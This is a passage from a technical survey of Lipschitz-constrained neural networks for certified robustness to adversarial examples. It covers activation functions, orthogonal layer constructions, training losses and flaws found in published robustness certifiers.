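To bring the product down to 1, we have to halve the weights of one layer, and the network then returns |x|/2. A classifier that used this function as its score would have half the margin, and therefore half the certified radius, of one that used |x|.

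Huster, Chiang and Chadha prove in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* that no larger ReLU network does better if the Lipschitz bound is the product of the layers' l-infinity norms.

### A limit on how much the slope can vary

Their proof follows the slope of the function along a line through the input space. They define the intrinsic variability of a slope as the total amount it changes along the line, plus the absolute values of the slopes at the two far ends. A linear function with slope 1 has variability 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. The absolute value function has slope −1 and then 1, so its variability is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4.

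Two facts limit how this quantity can grow inside a network:

1. A ReLU never increases it. Suppose a unit's input falls through zero with slope −a and later rises through zero with slope b. Its slope must change by at least a + b in between. After the ReLU, the slope goes from −a to 0 to b, which is a total change of exactly a + b. If the input instead stays negative all the way to one end, the ReLU removes the end slope c but adds a jump of size c where the input crosses zero.
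2. A weighted sum has at most the variability of its terms, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. A linear layer therefore multiplies the largest variability among its inputs by at most its largest row sum of absolute weights, which is its l-infinity norm.

Each input value changes along the line with a constant slope of at most 1, so it starts with a variability of at most 2. After all the layers,

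variability of the slope ≤ 2 × (product of the l-infinity norms)

The absolute value has variability 4, so a ReLU network needs a norm product of at least 2 to compute it, whatever the network's width or depth. The network with two ReLUs achieves this minimum. A zigzag that alternates between slopes 1 and −1 and turns m times has variability 2m + 2, so it requires a norm product of at least m + 1, although its true Lipschitz constant is 1. With nine turns, the norm product overestimates the Lipschitz constant by a factor of at least ten.

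Huster and colleagues add that the limit carries over to l2 because the spectral norm never exceeds the l-infinity norm. That inequality is false for some matrices, such as the column (1, 1), which has spectral norm √2 and l-infinity norm 1. But a similar limit does hold in l2 for networks with a single hidden layer. If unit i has input weight wᵢ and output weight vᵢ, switching it on or off changes the slope by |vᵢ · wᵢ|. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, these changes sum to at most ‖v‖ · ‖w‖, which is at most 1 if both layers have norm at most 1. The absolute value needs a change of 2, so the steepest symmetric V such a network can make has slopes of −1/2 and 1/2.

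Huster and colleagues penalised the norm product of a ReLU network with 500 hidden units on MNIST. Strengthening the penalty at first enlarged the region they could certify, then stopped helping and lowered clean accuracy. Certificates were about as weak on the training images as on new ones, and extra capacity hardly improved them, so the networks were underfitting. Much larger certificates should be possible, because 95% of MNIST images are at least 4.06 in l2 distance from any image of another class (4.58 for CIFAR-10).

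### Why monotone activations force a linear function

Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) settled the l2 case for exact representation in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*. Their theorem covers networks of any depth with one output, weight matrices of spectral norm at most 1, and activations that act on each unit separately, never decrease and have slope at most 1, such as ReLU, sigmoid and tanh. If the gradient of such a network has l2 norm 1 almost everywhere, the network is a linear function.

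The proof works backwards from the output. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by one layer after another, and none of these factors can lengthen it. To arrive at the input with length 1, the gradient must keep its full length at every layer. Let wᵢ be the output weight of unit i in the last hidden layer and sᵢ the slope of its activation, which lies between 0 and 1. Keeping the full length requires

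Σᵢ wᵢ² · (1 − sᵢ²) = 0

Every term is at least 0, so each unit has either output weight 0 or slope 1. A unit whose slope is 1 almost everywhere only adds a constant to its input, so the last two linear layers merge into one. The same argument applies to each earlier layer, so the whole network reduces to a single linear layer.

The absolute value has slope −1 or 1 everywhere except at 0, so the theorem excludes it. The theorem also excludes the signed distance to the decision boundary, which is positive on one side and negative on the other, unless the boundary is flat. As Brau and colleagues explain, a two-class score equal to this distance gives the largest possible certificate at every point, and its gradient has length 1 almost everywhere. A ReLU network with unit-norm layers can therefore represent such a score only if the boundary is flat.

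Real classifiers don't need a slope of 1 everywhere, but the same tradeoff between preserving gradient norm and being nonlinear applies to them. Anil and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with weights that allowed a Lipschitz constant of 10. The steepest slopes they observed in the ReLU networks were closer to 8, while networks with a sorting activation came much closer to 10. The ReLU networks preserved gradient norm by keeping more units on. In the worst case, about 10% of the units were on for every training image, so they behaved linearly on that data. In networks without a Lipschitz constraint, almost no unit was on for more than 40% of the images. Anil and colleagues say it is unclear how this affects what the networks can represent.

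### MaxMin and GroupSort

GroupSort sorts the values within small groups of units. MaxMin uses groups of two, turning each pair (a, b) into (max(a, b), min(a, b)). FullSort sorts all the units of a layer together. Because sorting only reorders values, its Jacobian is a permutation matrix, which preserves the length of every gradient in every norm. The theorem doesn't apply to GroupSort because each output depends on several units.

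MaxMin represents the absolute value with unit-norm layers:

1. The first layer has the column (1/√2, −1/√2) as its weights and turns x into (x/√2, −x/√2).
2. MaxMin puts the larger value first, which gives (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2).
3. The output layer has the row (1/√2, −1/√2) and returns |x|/2 + |x|/2 = |x|.

Both weight matrices have spectral norm 1, so the product of their norms equals the network's true Lipschitz constant, which is 1. For x = −3, the hidden pair is (−2.12, 2.12), MaxMin swaps the two values, and the output is 3.

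A MaxMin network can compute anything a ReLU network can under the same norm bounds, though it may need more width. The first output of MaxMin on the pair (x, 0) is ReLU(x). Pairing every unit with a constant zero and ignoring the second outputs adds only zeros to the weight matrices, which leaves their norms unchanged.

Group size doesn't change which functions the networks can represent. FullSort can imitate MaxMin if the network adds a different large constant to each pair, so that sorting never mixes the pairs. Conversely, several MaxMin layers can sort a whole list by repeatedly comparing neighbours. FullSort often needs fewer layers to represent a function, but Anil and colleagues found it harder to train.

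### The approximation theorem for GroupSort networks

Anil and colleagues proved more generally that GroupSort networks can approximate every scalar 1-Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded set of inputs. Scaling the output by K extends this result to K-Lipschitz functions. The usual approximation theorems for neural networks don't cover this case, because their constructions use weights with large norms.

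The proof rests on a variant of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a classical result about approximating continuous functions. Let L be a set of 1-Lipschitz functions on a closed and bounded set X. Suppose L has two properties:

- If f and g are in L, so are their pointwise maximum and minimum. Such a set is a lattice.
- For any two points x and y and any two values a and b that differ by at most the distance between x and y, some function in L takes the value a at x and b at y.

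Then L contains functions arbitrarily close to any 1-Lipschitz function g on X.

To see why, fix an allowed error η. Since g is 1-Lipschitz, its values at any two points x and y differ by no more than the distance between them, so by the second property there is a function f_xy that agrees with g at both. Hold x fixed. Since f_xy and g are both 1-Lipschitz, f_xy stays above g − η within a distance of η/2 from y. Finitely many such neighbourhoods cover X, and the maximum of the corresponding functions is above g − η everywhere and still equals g at x.

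This gives one function for each x. By the same reasoning, each function stays below g + η in a neighbourhood of its x, and finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover X. The minimum of the corresponding functions is below g + η everywhere. It is also above g − η everywhere, because each function is, and it is in L by the lattice property.

MaxMin networks have both properties. A single linear layer can take any two allowed values at two points, because the slope it needs is at most 1. A MaxMin network can also compute the maximum or minimum of two networks f and g. Running them side by side gives the pair (f(x), g(x)), one MaxMin unit outputs the maximum and the minimum, and the last layer selects one of them. If one network is shallower, extra layers that pass its value through unchanged make the depths equal.

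The choice of norm matters when the networks are placed side by side. Both read the same input, so their first weight matrices are stacked. The l-infinity norm of the stack is the larger of the two norms, so it stays at 1. The spectral norm can grow; for example, stacking two copies of the weight 1 gives a spectral norm of √2. The theorem therefore bounds the l-infinity norm of every layer after the first. For the first layer, it bounds a mixed norm that depends on how distances between inputs are measured.

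With this mixed norm, the theorem covers functions that are 1-Lipschitz in l2, but not networks in which every layer has spectral norm at most 1, the usual design for l2 certificates. Anil and colleagues left that case open, although they found no Lipschitz function that such networks failed to approximate in practice. Brau and colleagues describe the transfer to l2 as not immediate. The mixed norm also weakens the certificates for classifiers. Because it bounds each class score separately, the difference between two scores can change by up to twice the distance the input moves, so the certified radius is M/2 instead of M/√2.

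The proof doesn't guarantee a network of practical size either. If inputs have n values between 0 and 1 and distances are measured in the l-infinity norm, covering X takes about (1/η)ⁿ neighbourhoods of radius η/2. For a CIFAR image and an error η of 0.1, that is 10³⁰⁷² neighbourhoods. The depth can also grow without limit. *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks* (2019) points out that the classical approximation theorem needs only two layers, while no comparable result existed for Lipschitz networks.

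### Measured gains over ReLU

Anil and colleagues tested expressive power with the Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It equals the largest difference a 1-Lipschitz function can have between its average values on the two distributions. A 1-Lipschitz network trained to maximise this difference gives a lower bound on the distance, and a more expressive network gives a higher one. Anil and colleagues chose pairs of distributions exactly 1 apart, for which the best function is a cone of slope 1.

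| Activation | 128 inputs, 3 layers | 128 inputs, 7 layers | 512 inputs, 3 layers | 512 inputs, 7 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Maxout | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| MaxMin | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| FullSort | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Maxout keeps only the largest value of each group. The ReLU networks estimate only about half the true distance, and adding four layers barely helps. MaxMin does far better but needs more layers, while FullSort solves the problem with three. A cone is an ideal case for FullSort because its slope is 1 everywhere and sorting preserves that slope.

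The gap was similar for real images. Anil and colleagues estimated the distance between CIFAR-10 images and the output of an image generator, using networks three layers deep and 720 units wide. With orthogonal weight matrices, ReLU networks gave a lower bound of 1.39, MaxMin networks 2.08 and networks with groups of nine 2.23. When training limited only the largest singular value of each matrix, the bounds fell to 1.12 for ReLU and 1.62 for MaxMin, so the orthogonal weights also contributed to the gain.

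Both tests favour functions that are as steep as the limit allows. Classification is a less direct test, but its results were in the same direction. With l-infinity constraints on MNIST, MaxMin networks had higher clean accuracy, larger margins and better provable robustness than ReLU networks.

### Householder activations and other ways to fold

MaxMin leaves a pair (a, b) alone if a is larger and swaps the two values otherwise. Geometrically, it reflects half of the plane onto the other half, like folding a sheet of paper along the line a = b. Householder activations make the direction of the fold adjustable. As *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (2023) defines them, for a vector z of unit values and a vector v of length 1,

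σ(z) = z if z · v > 0, and z − 2(z · v)v otherwise

The second case reflects z across the line perpendicular to v, which preserves its length. Both cases give z on that line, so the function is continuous. With v = (1/√2, −1/√2), the activation is MaxMin. With v = (1, 0), it takes the absolute value of the first unit and leaves the second unchanged.

The second of these is closely related to β-Abs, the activation in LipNeXt by Hu and colleagues. β-Abs takes the absolute value of a fraction β of the units and leaves the others unchanged.

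If the linear layers can be any matrices with spectral norm at most 1, all these folds are equally expressive. Rotating the pair before the activation and reversing the rotation afterward turns one fold into another, and the neighbouring weight matrices can include both rotations without changing their norms. Any advantage of learned folds over MaxMin in such networks would therefore have to come from easier training.

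Other activations act on one unit at a time but are not monotonic, so the theorem of Anil and colleagues does not apply to them. An N-activation has slopes 1, −1 and 1, like the letter N, and training sets the positions of the two kinks. On a bounded range, one N-activation produces the same shape as absolute values in two successive layers. The function ||x| − c|, for example, has slope 1 between −c and 0, slope −1 between 0 and c, and slope 1 beyond c. Learned splines have many kinks and trainable slopes between −1 and 1. They include the ReLU, the absolute value and the N-activation as special cases, but training can also choose slopes near 0, which shrink the gradient.

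### ReLUs inside residual blocks

*Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* states that universal approximation requires an activation that preserves the gradient norm. This requirement holds for plain stacks of norm-bounded layers, but residual networks with ReLUs can avoid it.

The relevant residual blocks bound the block as a whole instead of adding up the constants of its branches. One design, CPL, computes

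x − (2/‖θ‖²) · θᵀ ReLU(θx + b)

where θ is a weight matrix, ‖θ‖ its spectral norm and b a vector of constants. With a single input, θ = 1 and b = 0, this is x − 2 · ReLU(x), which equals −|x|. Adding the constants of the branches would give a bound of 1 + 2 = 3, but the true constant is 1.

CPL is 1-Lipschitz for every θ, and the proof uses the fact about ReLUs behind LipSDP. Let the input change by Δ, let p = θΔ be the change in what goes into the ReLUs, and let q be the change in what comes out. Each ReLU satisfies qᵢ · (pᵢ − qᵢ) ≥ 0. The squared length of the block's output change is

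‖Δ − (2/‖θ‖²) · θᵀq‖² ≤ ‖Δ‖² − (4/‖θ‖²) · (p · q − q · q) ≤ ‖Δ‖²

The first step expands the square and uses ‖θᵀq‖ ≤ ‖θ‖ · ‖q‖. The second uses the fact about ReLUs.

In 2025, Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb proved that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLUs can approximate any scalar 1-Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded set, as Brau and colleagues report. The loss of expressive power therefore comes from combining ReLUs with a separate bound on every linear layer, not from ReLUs alone.

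Brau and colleagues regard the case of several outputs as unsolved, but Anil and colleagues state a result for it in l-infinity, so the open question mainly concerns l2. It matters for classifiers because they have one output per class. One can train a separate scalar network for each class, but the certificate then has a factor of 2 again instead of √2.

### Bounds that know which ReLUs exclude each other

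Another way to keep the ReLU is to use a tighter bound. In the network for |x|, the two units are never on together, but the norm product is computed as if they were. Huster and colleagues examined a bound by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang that, like SeqLip, takes the worst on-off pattern between two layers. For |x| this bound is exactly 1. On MNIST, training with it worked better than training with the norm product, and the trained network's slope varied more than is possible in any network whose norm product is as small as this bound.

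Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a similar idea in a bound for deep networks in *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants*. Their bound, the split spectral norm product, relies on pairs of units whose inputs are negatives of each other, such as x and −x. At most one unit of each pair can be on, so the bound uses the largest spectral norm over all parts of each weight matrix that contain no such pair. For |x|, this gives both layers a norm of 1.

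The gap between the spectral norm product and the split product grows quickly with depth. Shi and colleagues use the example of a tent function, 1/2 − |x − 1/2|, which has Lipschitz constant 1 and a spectral norm product of 2. Composing m copies gives a norm product of 2ᵐ, while the split product stays at 1. They use rescaled compositions of tents to approximate x², the basic building block for smooth functions. The error falls to 2^(−D) at depth D, and the split product never exceeds √(2e), about 2.33.

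Their main approximation result covers functions of d inputs, each between 0 and 1, with smoothness s, which roughly means bounded derivatives up to order s. If s is greater than d/2 + 1, ReLU networks of fixed width and depth proportional to D · log D approximate such a function with an error of order D^(−s/d), and the split product stays below a fixed limit however deep the network becomes.

They then consider regression from n noisy observations of such a function, where the noise has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. Their estimator minimises the average squared error plus a penalty on the split product. Up to a logarithmic factor, its expected squared error falls at the rate n^(−2s/(2s+d)), the best any method can achieve for functions of this smoothness. Its expected Lipschitz constant stays bounded as n and the depth grow. If an attacker can move a test input by an l2 distance of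 η, the bound on the estimator's squared error rises by at most a constant times η².

These results show that smoothness need not slow down learning in ReLU networks, but their assumptions are far from image classification. They require s to exceed 2 with two inputs and 1,537 with the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR image. The fixed limit on the split product can also be very large. For one part of the construction, the proof gives a limit of about 138 with one input and more than e to the power of a billion with two.

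In simulations, the fitted networks behaved much better than these limits suggest. Shi and colleagues trained networks eight units wide on 500 observations with one or two inputs. In one of the noisiest cases with two inputs, the penalty reduced the network's steepest slope from 25.0 to 7.3, compared with 8.9 for the true function, and lowered the test error by 17%. In a low-noise case with one input, it reduced the steepest slope from 20.8 to 14.3 but raised the error by about 5%.

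The split product still does not account for every pair of units that are never active together. It misses ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(−x − 1), for example, because their inputs are not exact negatives of each other. Their sum has Lipschitz constant 1, but the split product is 2.

### What piecewise linearity still costs

ReLU, MaxMin, Householder, β-Abs and N-activations are all piecewise linear. Leino (2023) argues in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* that this property limits Lipschitz certificates even if the bound on the Lipschitz constant is exact.

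A certificate at radius ε covers the points where the margin is at least ε times the Lipschitz constant, so the edge of the certified region is a curve of equal margin. In a piecewise linear network, these curves consist of straight pieces. But where the decision boundary has a corner, the points at distance ε from it form an arc around the corner. Straight pieces cannot match an arc exactly, so some robust points remain uncertified.

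Leino's example has two inputs and the score max(x₁, x₂), which is zero along a boundary with a right-angled corner at the origin. A MaxMin network with two hidden units computes this score with a norm product of 1. At (0.9, 0.9) the score is 0.9, so the certified radius is 0.9. The nearest boundary point is the origin, 1.27 away, so (0.9, 0.9) is robust at radius 1 but cannot be certified at that radius.

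The gap widens when more flat pieces meet at the corner. If d pieces meet at right angles, a point can be almost √d · ε from the boundary and still lack a certificate at radius ε. Leino considers the cube of width ε opposite the corner, where the network can't certify any point. The part of the cube within ε of the corner is a section of a ball, which fills 79% of the cube for d = 2 but only 0.25% for d = 10, so in ten dimensions almost all the points in the cube are robust but uncertified.

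Leino also proves that any decision boundary a Lipschitz function can produce is the boundary of some Lipschitz function whose certificate is exact everywhere, so the limitation does not come from using a global Lipschitz constant. The signed distance to the boundary is one such function. Its level curves round every corner, and a piecewise linear network needs many short pieces to approximate them.

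To measure the extra capacity, Leino placed two classes of points on either side of the right-angled corner, each at least ε away. Two hidden units are enough to represent a boundary that makes every point robust. But a trained network with 20 hidden units failed to certify some points, and only a network with 200 came close to certifying all of them.

The factor of 100 probably comes more from training, or from having only one hidden layer, than from the number of pieces required. The maximum of seven linear functions with slope 1, whose directions are spaced 15 degrees apart, has the same boundary and a certified edge within 1% of the true arc. Leino warns that it is hard to extrapolate from the toy example. The gap is also small at gentle corners. If the boundary turns by only 10 degrees, the certified edge and the true arc differ by at most 0.4% of ε. The capacity real image classifiers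 need for this purpose depends on how sharply their boundaries turn near the data, which Leino did not measure.

The networks with too few units also made the corner too blunt. A blunter corner is easier to certify but puts the boundary in the wrong place. A shortage of capacity can therefore show up as lower clean accuracy instead of a large gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack.

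Adding units has a drawback, because training rewards the network for rounding its level curves only near training images. A new image near a different corner may be classified correctly and robustly but still receive no certificate. Leino suggests smooth activations that preserve the gradient norm. As indirect support, he cites randomised smoothing, which rounds every corner automatically by averaging over noisy copies of the image. At the time, it had clearly higher certified accuracy than deterministic methods, although its guarantees hold only with high probability.

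## Layers built to keep the norm bound tight

Activations such as MaxMin keep the nonlinear part of a network from loosening the norm bound, but linear layers also loosen it if they stretch some directions less than others. An orthogonal matrix W preserves length in every direction, so ‖Wx‖ = ‖x‖ for every x. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so a stack of them has Lipschitz constant 1 at any depth, equal to the product of their norms. With square orthogonal matrices and MaxMin activations, the network's Jacobian is orthogonal wherever it exists, so the bound stays tight across layers.

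Dividing each matrix by its spectral norm also makes every layer 1-Lipschitz, but it scales all singular values by the same factor, so the small ones stay small relative to the largest. The matrices diag(2, 0.5) and diag(0.5, 2) become diag(1, 0.25) and diag(0.25, 1). Together they multiply every input by 0.25, while the product of their spectral norms still gives a Lipschitz bound of 1. Five such pairs shrink the margins to about a thousandth of their size, and the certified radii shrink with them.

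The Parseval penalty only pulls weights towards orthogonality. Later constructions guarantee a constant of at most 1, at least in exact arithmetic.

### Weights computed from free parameters

In the most common approach, training updates an unconstrained matrix θ, and the layer multiplies its input by W = Φ(θ), where Φ is a fixed formula whose result always satisfies the bound. Two such formulas start from A = θ − θᵀ, whose transpose is −A. The Cayley transform is

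W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹

and the matrix exponential is

W = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

The Cayley transform and the exponential both give an orthogonal matrix for every θ. The exponential does so because the transpose of exp(A) is exp(−A), which is its inverse. In two dimensions, A has a single free number, with a above the diagonal and −a below it. For a = 0.5, the Cayley transform gives the matrix with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), a rotation by 53 degrees, and the exponential gives a rotation by 29 degrees. Every value of a gives a rotation, so gradient descent can change a freely.

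A convolution is also a linear layer, but its full matrix is too large to invert. If the convolution wraps around the edges of the image, a Fourier transform splits this matrix into one small matrix per spatial frequency, and the layer is 1-Lipschitz if each of these has spectral norm at most 1. On a 32 × 32 feature map, a Cayley layer therefore orthogonalises up to 1,024 matrices. The resulting kernel is as large as the image, so the layer works in frequency space and needs a Fourier transform and its inverse on every forward pass, even after training.

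Skew orthogonal convolutions (SOC) instead apply the exponential series as repeated convolutions. Brau and colleagues explain that SOC must recompute the series for each input, so computation at test time grows with the number of terms. Cutting the series short also breaks exact orthogonality. With a = 0.5, stopping after A²/2 gives a matrix that stretches lengths by a factor of 1.008.

### Rescaling that ends close to orthogonal

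Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, avoid inverses and series. Their AOL layer divides each column of θ by its own factor:

W = θ · D^(−1/2), where D is diagonal and Dᵢᵢ = Σⱼ |θᵀθ|ᵢⱼ

Each diagonal entry of D − θᵀθ is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, so the matrix has no negative eigenvalues. For any v, setting u = D^(−1/2)v gives

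‖Wv‖² = uᵀθᵀθu ≤ uᵀDu = ‖v‖²

For θ = diag(2, 0.5), D is diag(4, 0.25) and W is the identity, whereas dividing θ by its spectral norm gives singular values of 1 and 0.25. AOL gives an exactly orthogonal W whenever the columns of a square θ are at right angles. If the columns overlap, at least one singular value falls below 1, as with the columns (1, 0) and (1, 1), which give 1 and 0.41. Training tends to reduce the overlap, and Prach and Lampert report that the learned matrices end up close to orthogonal.

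### Residual layers with the activation built in

The previous section showed that the CPL layer, x − (2/‖θ‖²) · θᵀ ReLU(θx + b), is 1-Lipschitz as a whole. It divides by a single number, so it has the same weakness as spectral normalisation. For θ = diag(2, 0.5) and b = 0, CPL maps x₁ to −|x₁| but is almost linear in x₂, where the slope only falls from 1 to 0.875 when x₂ is positive.

SLL, from *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023), replaces the single number by AOL's matrix D:

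x − 2θ · D⁻¹ · ReLU(θᵀx + b)

With the same θ, this gives (−|x₁|, −|x₂|), so both coordinates fold fully. The proof for CPL also works here, with the inequality between θᵀθ and D replacing the spectral norm.

### Optimising on the set of orthogonal matrices

LipNeXt, the architecture by Hu and colleagues, has no free parameter θ. Its weight matrices start out orthogonal, and the optimiser moves them only to other orthogonal matrices. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W and α the learning rate, the basic update is

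W ← W · exp(−α · S), where S = ½ · (WᵀG − GᵀW)

S is skew-symmetric, so the exponential is orthogonal, and so is the new W. If W is the identity, the gradient G has rows (1, 3) and (1, 2), and the step size α is 0.001, an ordinary gradient step would give a matrix with rows (0.999, −0.003) and (−0.001, 0.998), which shrinks some directions. Here S has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), which leaves out the part of G that would only stretch or shrink, so the update is a rotation by 0.001 radians.

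SOC exponentiates the whole parameter, which may be large, while LipNeXt exponentiates only the change A in one step. Large models train with small steps, so a few terms of the exponential series are enough. LipNeXt stops after A²/2 if the Frobenius norm of A (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is below 0.05, and adds terms for larger steps. At that threshold, the error stretches a length by at most two parts in ten million. Over 10,000 steps this could add up to 0.2%, so the optimiser resets all singular values to 1 once per epoch. Each update needs at most five extra matrix multiplications.

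The update works only for matrices, and Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent for convolution kernels. LipNeXt therefore mixes information across the image by shifting some channels one position up, down, left or right. This shift preserves lengths and needs no weights.

Hu and colleagues justify the shift with a theorem. It states that a single-channel convolution that wraps around the edges preserves lengths only if its kernel has one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1, which makes it a shift. Their proof has a gap, and the claim is false for very small images, such as a row of three pixels, where the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) also preserves lengths. The claim holds when the image is at least twice as wide as the kernel, because a length-preserving kernel must be orthogonal to every shifted copy of itself. A kernel with more than one non-zero entry has a shifted copy that overlaps it at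 only one non-zero entry of each, so their dot product is not zero. Convolutions that mix channels have more freedom, as SOC and the Cayley layers show.

### What the constructions cost

LiResNet estimates spectral norms by power iteration and penalises their product in the loss. BRONet builds orthogonal convolutions in frequency space from reflections of the form I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ. Hu and colleagues measured training time on ImageNet with eight H100 GPUs.

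| Network | Parameters | Arithmetic | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 32-bit | 5.3 |
| BRONet | 86 million | complex numbers | 10.5 |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 16-bit (bfloat16) | 8.9 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 16-bit (bfloat16) | 17.8 |

Per parameter, LipNeXt trains 12 to 14 times faster than LiResNet and BRONet, partly because of differences in arithmetic. LiResNet sometimes overflowed in bfloat16, and BRONet uses complex numbers, whose memory and compute overhead Hu and colleagues compare to that of 64-bit arithmetic.

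Among the other constructions, AOL and SLL need the product θᵀθ at every training step, and CPL needs an estimate of ‖θ‖. Training also has to backpropagate through the layer's formula. At test time, a network can store the finished weights of an AOL or dense Cayley layer and run as fast as an ordinary network.

Published accuracy comparisons often do not separate the effect of the layer construction from that of the architecture. *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021), which introduced CPL, states that its layers differ too much from SOC and Cayley layers to be tested in the same architecture. Hu and colleagues compare LipNeXt with earlier CIFAR-10 networks that range from 18 million parameters for one orthogonal design to 236 million for CPL and SLL. Brau and colleagues decline to rank the constructions because the best choice depends on the available memory,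 the architecture and the target radius.

### Why attention has no finite constant

Attention replaces each token (the vector for one image patch or word) with a weighted average of all tokens. The weights come from a softmax over dot products between tokens, so both the weights and the values being averaged depend on the input.

Take three tokens that are single numbers, u, t and −t, and set all weight matrices to 1. The output for the first token is

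( u·e^(u²) + t·e^(ut) − t·e^(−ut) ) / ( e^(u²) + e^(ut) + e^(−ut) )

Dot-product self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant when its tokens are unbounded. With three scalar tokens u, t and −t, and identity query, key and value maps, the output at the first token has slope (1 + 2t²)/3 in u at u = 0. That slope is 67 for t = 10 and about 6,667 for t = 100. A tiny change in u shifts the attention average towards t or −t, which can be arbitrarily far apart. If the tokens are bounded, the constant is finite, but it can grow with the square of their size.

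One replacement for dot-product attention scores pairs of tokens by their negative squared distance. This is Lipschitz, but the bound worsens with sequence length. LipsFormer uses a scaled cosine similarity and also replaces layer normalisation, whose slope becomes arbitrarily large as a token's variance approaches zero. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. LipNeXt leaves out attention and relies on its shifts, without which its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 85.0% to 62.2%.

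### How the loss allocates the slope

A 1-Lipschitz network can still have margins close to zero, in which case its certificates are correct but useless. Because the slope is limited, the training loss determines which images get large margins.

The standard method uses the training loss of Tsuzuku and colleagues with its offset m, usually √2 · L · ε, and also divides all scores by a temperature t. With two classes and margin M, the loss is

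t · log(1 + e^(−(M − m)/t))

and it pushes the margin up with strength 1/(1 + e^((M − m)/t)). For L = 1 and ε = 36/255, m is 0.2. At t = 1, the strength is 0.52 for an image with margin 0.1, which is not yet certified, and 0.40 for one with margin 0.6, which is certified with room to spare. At t = 0.05, the strengths are 0.88 and 0.0003, so training concentrates on images that fall short of the target. High temperatures keep raising margins that are already sufficient. This helps certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy, as Brau and colleagues report.

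GloRo, a training method by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, adds an extra class that means "not certified". Its score is the runner-up's score plus √2 · L · ε, where L is the Lipschitz bound and ε is the certification radius. With L = 1 and ε = 36/255, the added term is about 0.2. If the two highest scores are 0.90 and 0.75, the extra class scores about 0.95, which is the highest score because the margin of 0.15 is below 0.2. Ordinary cross-entropy over all the classes, including the extra one, trains the network for accuracy and certification together.

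EMMA, the loss used for LipNeXt, adapts the offset to each image, so the network needs the full radius only against the class that is close. BRONet's logit annealing reduces the pressure to enlarge the margin on images that already exceed the target comfortably, which leaves more capacity for the other images.

### When the computed bound is too small

The certificate divides the margin by L, so an underestimate of L makes the radius too large. Power iteration, which many of these methods use, can only err in that direction. It repeatedly multiplies a vector v by WᵀW and returns ‖Wv‖/‖v‖, which never exceeds the spectral norm. For W = diag(1, 0.9) and a starting vector (0.1, 1), five rounds give 0.908 instead of 1. Ten layers with the same error would inflate every certified radius by a factor of 2.6. Orthogonal weights avoid this error because every vector gives the exact norm.

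Gram iteration gives an upper bound on the norm that tightens with each round. It replaces W with WᵀW n times, then takes the 2ⁿ-th root of the result's Frobenius norm. For the same matrix, five rounds give 1.00002.

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, built a certifier on Gram iteration and exact fractions, with a machine-checked proof that the code is correct. Along the way they found three flaws in GloRo's published code:

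- A bug in the power iteration produced far too small a constant for layers with small weights. They took an ordinary MNIST network, repeatedly halved one layer's weights and doubled the next layer's, and so left the network's behaviour essentially unchanged. GloRo's code then reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at an l2 radius of 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images.
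- The code certified any input whose class scores were all equal, at every radius.
- Floating-point rounding gave a constant of 0 for networks with extremely small weights.

Only the third flaw comes from rounding, and the striking MNIST result comes from the first. On a network trained in the normal way, the verified certifier certified 95.74% of MNIST test images at radius 0.3, and GloRo's code certified 95.76%.

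The verified certifier still assumes that the network computes with exact real numbers. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) shows that the certifier issues false certificates for networks that run in 32-bit arithmetic. Strictly speaking, such a network has no finite Lipschitz constant. Two almost identical inputs can fall on opposite sides of a rounding threshold, and the resulting jump in output does not shrink as the inputs get closer.

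For naturally trained networks, the false certificates were at radii of 0.000002 or less, and a search at the standard radii found none. An attacker who controls the weights can produce false certificates at much larger radii. Murray added a constant of a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and cancelled it in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but the rounding errors grow about a millionfold. The network kept 98.33% accuracy, and the search refuted 24 certificates at radius 0.3. After similar changes, the search refuted 204 certificates on Fashion-MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10, about 8% of those issued. These counts are lower bounds because the search can miss counterexamples.

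Murray's remedy is to subtract a bound on how far rounding can move the scores from the margin. On MNIST, this lowers certified robust accuracy only from 95.40% to 95.17%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy falls from 35.95% to 16.96%, though checking the network against a 64-bit run raises it to 27.52%. The correction does not lower certified accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic, but the method certifies no images in 16-bit arithmetic.

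The 16-bit result matters for LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues train in bfloat16. Murray's certifier rejects any layer whose number of inputs times the rounding unit is at least 1. In bfloat16 that happens at 256 inputs, and the ImageNet versions of LipNeXt have layers at least 4,096 wide. Getting this kind of certificate would require running the trained network in higher precision.

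## How many parameters a smooth fit to noisy data needs

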